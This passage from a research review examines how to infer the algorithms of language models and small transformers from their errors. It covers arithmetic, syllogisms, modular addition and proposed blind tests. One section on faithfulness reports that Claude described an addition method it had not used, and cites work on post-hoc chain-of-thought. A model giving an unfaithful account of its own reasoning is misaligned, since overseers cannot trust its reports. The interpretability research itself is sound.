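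Information gain shows where a shortcut would work, but not whether a model uses it, because a solver that makes occasional mistakes in the school method would also be most accurate on the first and last digits. It also predicts only which digits a model will get right, not what it will write in the other positions.

To test the matching claim, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the partial calculations needed for each test problem had appeared in training. These calculations were much more common for problems the model solved than for those it got wrong. But common calculations may simply be easier, and the researchers acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation because they had no access to the models' activations.

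"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) found that propagation errors, where a step is wrong because its inputs were wrong, usually outnumbered local errors, where a step is wrong despite correct inputs. It concluded that the models could do single steps but not put them together. Simple slips would give the same result. Suppose a solution is a chain of 20 steps, each using the result of the one before, and the model slips on 2% of them. On average, it will make about ten propagation errors for every local one, because a single slip makes every later step wrong.

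Dziri and colleagues argued mathematically that accuracy must collapse as problems get longer. If a model goes wrong at each step with probability ε and recovers by luck with probability at most c, its accuracy on very long problems is at most c/(c + ε). With ε at 2% and c at 0.1%, the limit is about 5%, but if c is 10%, the limit is 83%. The argument therefore depends on recovery being rare, but their own data on the puzzles and the number-choosing task contained many restoration errors.

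Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) respond more directly in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They studied a transformer, the type of network behind all these language models, that had learned multi-digit multiplication. It uses attention to store the products of pairs of digits and retrieve them when needed. They also got a model to learn the task by training it to predict the running sum as well. The failures that Dziri and colleagues saw therefore don't come from a limit on what transformers can represent, but training on questions and answers often doesn't lead them to a working method. GPT-3 and GPT-4 may well have matched fragments, but these results weaken the idea that every such model must.

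### Believable conclusions

Default intrusions also occur in multi-step reasoning. For example, the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, since mice also need water and are not flowers. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such arguments belief bias. A simple candidate for the underlying procedure is to call an argument valid if its conclusion is true.

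In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same logic problems to people and to models including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both groups were more accurate when valid arguments had true conclusions and invalid ones had false conclusions, and their most common error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Arguments that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models, even among arguments of the same kind.

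Even if people and models find the same items hard, they may not reason alike. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied people's mistakes from training text, or that both may have learned to expect believable statements because most statements they encounter are believable.

People and models made different mistakes on a harder task. The solver sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7 and has to pick two that would test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choice is D and 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. People tended to choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. Models did this less often, but were more likely than people to pick a card like F, which can't break the rule. This difference is not entirely certain, since another way of scoring the models' probabilities brought some of their errors closer to people's.

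Belief bias also appears in newer models. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested several of these models with and without written working. The table shows how often two of them judged arguments correctly.

| Argument | Qwen2.5 32B, answer only | Qwen2.5 32B, with working | Qwen3 14B, answer only | Qwen3 14B, with working |
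|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

A solver that looked only at the conclusion would score 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, so neither model relied on the conclusion alone. Without written working, Qwen3 mostly failed by rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions, whereas people typically make the opposite error of accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Both patterns are called "belief bias", so a diagnosis should specify which one a model has.

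Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the bias inside the models. They found one direction in the activations that separates arguments the model labels valid from those it labels invalid, and another that separates statements it labels true from those it labels false. The two directions were quite similar (0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical), while the validity direction had little in common with directions for unrelated concepts. Adding the "true" direction to the activations could change a model's verdict from invalid to valid. The models therefore seem to mix up validity and truth rather than apply a separate rule about believable conclusions.

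The strongest models now make very few of these errors. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. They measured bias as accuracy where truth and logic agree minus accuracy where they conflict. Bias was below 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6 and gpt-oss-20b, all of which were at least 99% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same verdict 99% of the time when invented words replaced the real ones, as a general procedure for these arguments would.

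The large biases that Poddar and colleagues report for weaker models are less reliable. They counted arguments with invented words as unbelievable, which left 58 valid and 64 invalid unbelievable arguments but only 18 valid and 20 invalid believable ones. A model that called every argument invalid would score 78% where believability and validity agree and 26% where they conflict, an apparent bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest bias at 47 points, called only 16% of the valid arguments valid, so its errors may come more from a tendency to answer "invalid" than from belief.

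A test with equal numbers of all four kinds of argument avoids this. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a 2026 competition for language researchers that used such a test, with 960 arguments, and lowered a system's score if its accuracy depended on whether conclusions were believable.

### Whether the working records the procedure

Finding the first wrong step explains a wrong answer only if the answer came from the steps. Researchers call written working faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a correct method that it hadn't used.

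Errors are a good way to test whether a model uses its written working. If every step is right, the working and any hidden calculation lead to the same answer, so a researcher can't tell which one the model used. If a step is wrong, they can lead to different answers. For example, a model calculating 49 × 7 might write 7 × 4 = 24. If it then answers 303, it almost certainly used its working, since 303 follows from 24 and is otherwise an unlikely answer. If it answers 343, the correct product, it got its answer some other way.

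Dziri and colleagues tested a model on multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it hadn't trained on, and found that 82.3% of the right answers came with at least one error in the working. Some of those errors may have been harmless differences from the reference solution. The figure also leaves out wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a faulty step led to a wrong answer. Prabhakar and colleagues' cipher tests do show this. In those tests, faulty working led GPT-4 to a wrong answer far more often when the right answer was unlikely text, so how much a model's answer depends on its working can vary from problem to problem.

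More recent measurements show that written working can greatly affect a model's answers. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment, it cut Qwen2.5's belief bias from 0.35 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means that believability alone decides the answer. The bias couldn't have fallen this much if the working had only justified answers the model would have given anyway. But this doesn't show that each written step describes what the model computed at that point. Poddar and colleagues found almost no effect from telling models to think step by step, perhaps because their prompt also demanded a one-word response.

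Several papers examine answers that a model settles on early. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies reading such answers from a model's activations and changing them, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) studies reasoning that may play no part in the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between what open models write while thinking and their final answers.

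Looking for the first wrong step could mislead a researcher if the model computes its answer before it writes the working. Suppose a model has already computed 303 for 7 × 49 and writes 7 × 4 = 24 to make the working match. The researcher would find a multiplication error, although the model may be able to calculate 7 × 4 correctly. Two checks are to ask for 7 × 4 on its own and to ask for 7 × 49 many times without working. If 303 is the usual answer without working, the written error may be a result of the wrong answer rather than its cause.

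A researcher can also change the working, for example by replacing 28 with 24 in a correct solution to 49 × 7, and let the model continue from there. If the model answers 303, it relies on what is written. If it answers 343 and points out the mistake, it reads its working and checks it. If it answers 343 without comment, it probably isn't using that step, and a bug found there would be weak evidence of how it multiplies.

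## Testing the method on networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers usually can't check a diagnosis of a language model, because nobody knows which procedure the model follows. They could check one on a network that other researchers have already reverse-engineered. If someone could work out that network's procedure from its answers alone, researchers would have more reason to trust the method on models that nobody understands.

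### A blind test

Whoever makes the diagnosis mustn't know how the network works, since anyone who expects a particular procedure can easily find signs of it in a list of errors. The test therefore needs two groups of people:

1. One group chooses, say, 20 reverse-engineered networks. Some follow a correct procedure but make slips, some have a bug, and some combine many narrow rules. The group writes down how each network works and how much of this a diagnosis has to get right.
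2. The other group can give each network any problem it likes but sees only the answers.
3. This group commits to a diagnosis of each network. It writes down a procedure, a slip rate and the answers it expects on a set of new problems, or reports that it found no procedure.
4. The groups compare the diagnoses with the records. They score the predicted answers separately from the described steps, because a wrong description of the steps can still predict every answer.

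The test needs to include networks without bugs, because someone who reports a bug every time will be right about every network that has one. If the three kinds of network are about equally common, random guessing would classify about seven of the 20 correctly, and 12 or more only about 1% of the time.

A brief literature search found no published study that ran such a test blind. In the closest work, researchers looked inside a network first and examined its errors afterwards.

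### Carries through a run of nines

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Each digit is a token, and the network outputs the answer from left to right.

To work out how the network adds, they looked at which digits each head reads and disabled the heads one at a time. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head adds the two digits in that column, another checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or adds up to 9, and the last checks whether the column after that produces a carry. On sums without carries, disabling the first head raised the average loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right token, so a probability of 100% gives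 a loss of 0 and a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69.)

So the network looks two columns ahead, one more than the lookahead rule proposed for larger models. It should fail when a carry has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9, because the carry then starts three columns away. The table shows what solvers with different ranges would write if they left out any carry that starts beyond their range.

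| Columns the solver looks ahead | 45 + 55 | 445 + 555 | 4445 + 5555 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 000 | 0900 | 09900 |
| Two | 100 | 0000 | 09000 |
| Three | 100 | 1000 | 00000 |
| All (correct) | 100 | 1000 | 10000 |

Quirke and Barez predicted that sums like 445 + 555 would be hard for the network, and found that it had high loss on them but low loss on simpler sums like 45 + 55. This confirms which sums are hard, but it doesn't show whether the network answers 0000 to 445 + 555, as the two-column rule predicts.

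The losses they report for each digit fit the rule less well. The rule can get only the first three of the six answer digits wrong, since the others have too few columns to their right. But the highest loss, 0.046, was on the tens digit, which the rule always gets right. The first two digits had losses below 0.001, although the rule should get each of them wrong in about 0.45% of random sums. Whenever the network prefers a wrong digit, it gives the right one a probability of at most 50%, so the average loss on each of these digits should be at least 0.003, and higher in training data with extra carry chains. Quirke and Barez say the network seems to use a better method for the first two digits, but they haven't worked out what it is.

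Their losses by type of sum are also puzzling. Sums in which a carry passes through a 9 had the lowest average loss, under 0.001, and sums without carries had the highest, 0.021. Quirke and Barez consider these averages uninformative because some types were much rarer than others in training, but a type the network often failed on would have a high average loss however rare it was. Either few of the sums with a carry through a 9 had long chains, or the table contains a mistake.

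Quirke, Neo and Barez provide better evidence in a later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024). They retrained the one-layer design and tested it on a million sums, of which it got 12,621 wrong. The two-column rule predicts 13,500 errors per million random sums. A column produces a carry 45% of the time, and the next two columns both add up to 9 in 1% of cases, so this pattern occurs at a given position in 0.45% of sums. It can start in any of three columns, which gives 1.35%. A solver that looks only one column ahead would get about 17% wrong. If the test used ordinary random sums, the count is strong evidence for the two-column rule.

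The count is still about 900 lower than predicted, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 230. The network must therefore solve some sums that the rule gets wrong.

The paper also gives 0901 as the network's answer to 555 + 446. A solver that looks one column ahead would give that answer, while the two-column rule gives 0001. The example may be only an illustration, because a network that usually made this mistake would fail far more often than 1.3% of the time. Anyone with the 12,621 wrong answers could settle this by checking them against both rules.

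### Two algorithms that are both right

Error patterns can't distinguish two networks that never make errors, but the networks' confidence might. The best example comes from modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If that number is 59, then 40 + 30 = 11.

Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned this task. According to *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the transformer placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles, like the clock that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for GPT-J. Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks and found that some used another method, which they called the Pizza algorithm.

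A Pizza network also places the numbers around a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two being added. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This is hard when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

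The two methods give a possible answer c the following scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between one number and the next, which is 2πk/59 if consecutive numbers are k places apart. When c is the right answer, the cosine in both formulas is 1. A Clock network's confidence should therefore be the same for every pair, while a Pizza network's should depend on the difference between a and b.

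The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed had three main circles, with consecutive numbers 17, 3 and 44 places apart. The table shows the score that each circle gives to the right answer, according to the formula.

| Difference between a and b | 17 places | 3 places | 44 places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
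| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Each circle is weak on different pairs of inputs, and the other circles compensate. The network gets every sum right but should be much less confident about 36 + 10 than about 23 + 23, although both equal 46.

Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. They took the spread of the right answers' scores among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided it by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference between the numbers explains nearly all the variation in these scores, and a value near 1 means it explains almost none. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for a Clock network.

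Someone who can see only the networks' probabilities could run much the same test, because the difference between two answers' log probabilities equals the difference between their scores. In a Pizza network, this difference is proportional to the first factor in the formula.

Zhong and colleagues also produced errors by damaging the networks. When they kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4% of sums right and the Clock network got all of them right. The errors fell where the formula predicts, so they identify the algorithm, but damaging a network this way requires access to its internals.

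He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, derive a general limit on such tests. They define D* as the average information one trial gives against the closest alternative that would make a claim about a network false. Confirming the claim with an error rate of α takes at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. If the alternative produces the same data, D* is 0 and no number of trials is enough. One of their examples compares a network whose units feed back into each other with a chain of units that gives the same outputs. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four.

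### Disputes over the answer key

A blind test needs a correct record of each network's algorithm, and researchers disagree about which algorithm these networks use. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same one. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and studied whole groups of neurons rather than single neurons. In both networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the filled-in disc expected from the Pizza algorithm, and the neurons were most active when a and b were close. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

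That description of the neurons may be right, but something must still cause the difference in confidence. A diagnostician could correctly report that the two networks behave differently and still lose marks for calling them different algorithms.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes both networks more abstractly. Its account starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which remainders can be enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In this account, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on its circle, and the network outputs the answer with the most combined support from the active neurons. Clock and Pizza would then be two ways to carry out one algorithm.

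This description is close to a vote among narrow rules, although the rules follow a common plan and cover every input. Whoever writes the answer key would have to decide beforehand whether to accept "general algorithm", "heuristic ensemble", or either as the right diagnosis.

Researchers have also had to correct a reverse-engineered algorithm. According to McCracken and colleagues, one group proposed that networks combine permutations (reorderings of a list) using a generalised form of the Clock algorithm. A later group trained networks under identical conditions, reverse-engineered them and found a different method.

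### Multiplication errors and their cause

Bai and colleagues compared two small networks trained to multiply four-digit numbers. One learned from examples with written working, which the researchers gradually removed, and got every product right. The other was trained only on questions and answers and got about 1% right.

The failing network's errors occur at the digit positions where its mechanism is faulty. It learned the ones, tens and leading digits of the answer first, then the hundreds digit, but never the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leading digit. When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time, some changes that should have affected the scores for these middle digits did not. Probes also recovered the running total needed for these digits much less accurately than in the successful network.

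This explains where the errors are, but it doesn't predict which wrong digits the network writes. The errors also seem to have more structure than this explains. The failing network got about 81% of individual digits right. If the four digits it learned were always right, it got about 62% of the other four right, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Independent errors at the same rate on each of those four digits would leave about 15% of products completely right, but only about 1% were. Some middle digits must fail much more often than others, or the network must tend to get one wrong when it gets the others right.

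The mechanism also suggests a test that uses only the network's answers. A researcher could give the network pairs of problems that differ in one input digit and whose correct products differ in a middle digit. If the network does not use that input digit, it should output the same middle digit for both.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes what such failures mean, arguing that multiplication needs distant digits only because people write numbers as a line of text. If we instead arrange the products of all pairs of digits in a grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The failure that Bai and colleagues found would then depend on how the problem is written, much as GPT-3.5's addition errors depended on how the digits were grouped.

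### Networks built to order

Instead of taking a trained network apart, researchers can build one that follows a procedure of their choice.

Researchers can write the algorithm as a program and compile it into a transformer by calculating, without any training, parameters that make the network run the program. DeepMind's Tracr was an early compiler. *ALTA* (2024) describes another and includes an addition program that works from right to left and keeps track of the carry, as a child does. The compiled network has six attention heads and two more layers than the longer number has digits, so adding two five-digit numbers takes seven layers.

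To plant a bug, a researcher would edit the program before compiling it. Suppose that a column passes on a carry only if its own two digits add up to 10 or more, so a carry into a column whose digits add up to 9 goes no further. The network would then answer 0900 for 445 + 555. It would give the same answer to every sum as a solver that works from left to right and looks one column ahead, because both add 1 to a column exactly when the digits in the next column to the right add up to at least 10. Someone who sees only the answers could therefore describe the network as working from left to right when it works from right to left, which is the identifiability problem again.

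A compiled network would be a good test of whether a diagnostician can find a procedure at all, but a poor test of separating slips from bugs, because it makes no slips unless the researcher adds noise to its parameters. Unlike a large language model, it also has no half-learned shortcuts or habits from other tasks that could interfere. Its parameters look nothing like those of a trained network, but this matters less when diagnosing from errors than when studying a network's internals.

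InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to follow known programs. The training rewards a network both for giving the right answers and for carrying out particular steps of the program in particular parts of itself. These networks should be closer to ordinary ones and can make mistakes that nobody planned, so they could test whether a diagnostician recognises slips. But each does only one small task, and if training left a network getting some answers in another way, the record of how it works would be wrong about those answers.

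A third option is to train a network on wrong answers generated by a bug, for example using the programs in MalruleLib. A researcher could train one small network on subtractions that follow smaller-from-larger and another on answers from dozens of unrelated narrow rules, then ask a diagnostician which is which. This would test whether errors can distinguish a flawed general algorithm from a heuristic ensemble. Training an existing language model on the buggy answers would be the closest of these tests to a real diagnosis, because the model would keep its old ways of subtracting, which might sometimes override the bug.

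The researcher knows which procedure produced the training answers but not which procedure the network learned from them. A network might reproduce smaller-from-larger through a large set of narrow rules rather than one procedure. The researcher could check this by training the network on three-digit problems and testing it on five-digit ones, but it might fail because the numbers are longer rather than because it lacks a procedure.

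### Few errors and small networks

The networks that researchers understand best tend to make very few errors. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, adding extra examples of the long carries that earlier versions got wrong. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million problems, and several made none, so their answers would provide almost no error patterns to diagnose. The accurate networks that could add all used the same algorithm, which marks each column as certain to carry, certain not to carry or uncertain, and then resolves the uncertain ones.

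Rare errors are also easy to miss. An early version of the subtraction networks answered −000000 when it subtracted a number from itself. Two random six-digit numbers are equal about once in a million times, so a million random problems would include about one that triggers this bug. Someone who thought to test equal numbers would find it immediately.

Some of the 46 networks made many more errors. One that could add and subtract 11-digit numbers got 11,066 additions in a million wrong. But Quirke and colleagues confirmed the shared method only in the accurate networks, so there is no confirmed algorithm to check a diagnosis of this one against.

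Even in the accurate networks, the description is incomplete. In a five-digit adder, the researchers kept only the 48 of 152 parts that their description used and replaced the activity of the rest with its average. The network kept 94% of its accuracy. When they instead replaced that activity with activity from other problems, a harsher test, the network kept 62%. Keeping a random set of 48 parts preserved none of the accuracy, so the description clearly covers the most important parts of the network. But a diagnostician might find something real that it leaves out.

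Equally accurate networks can also differ internally in ways that may not matter. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 were always right. The smallest group of units that carried the result had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This may be the same algorithm spread over more units, in which case nobody should expect a diagnosis to detect the difference.

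Success on these networks might not carry over to large models. The networks that Quirke and colleagues trained have about 10 million parameters, while Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to large models, and they point out that Claude adds by a mixture of methods. Familiar answers can also interfere with a large model's arithmetic in ways that could never occur in a network trained only on sums. The neuron study of Llama 3 8B could be used to check a diagnosis of a large model, but it covers only problems whose answers fit in one token.

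The one-layer adder may be the best place to start a blind test. It makes enough errors to study, and the two-column rule predicts a specific wrong answer for each sum that should fail. Its builders have also given two incompatible descriptions of its errors, so a diagnosis based only on the network's answers could correct the published account as well as be checked against it.
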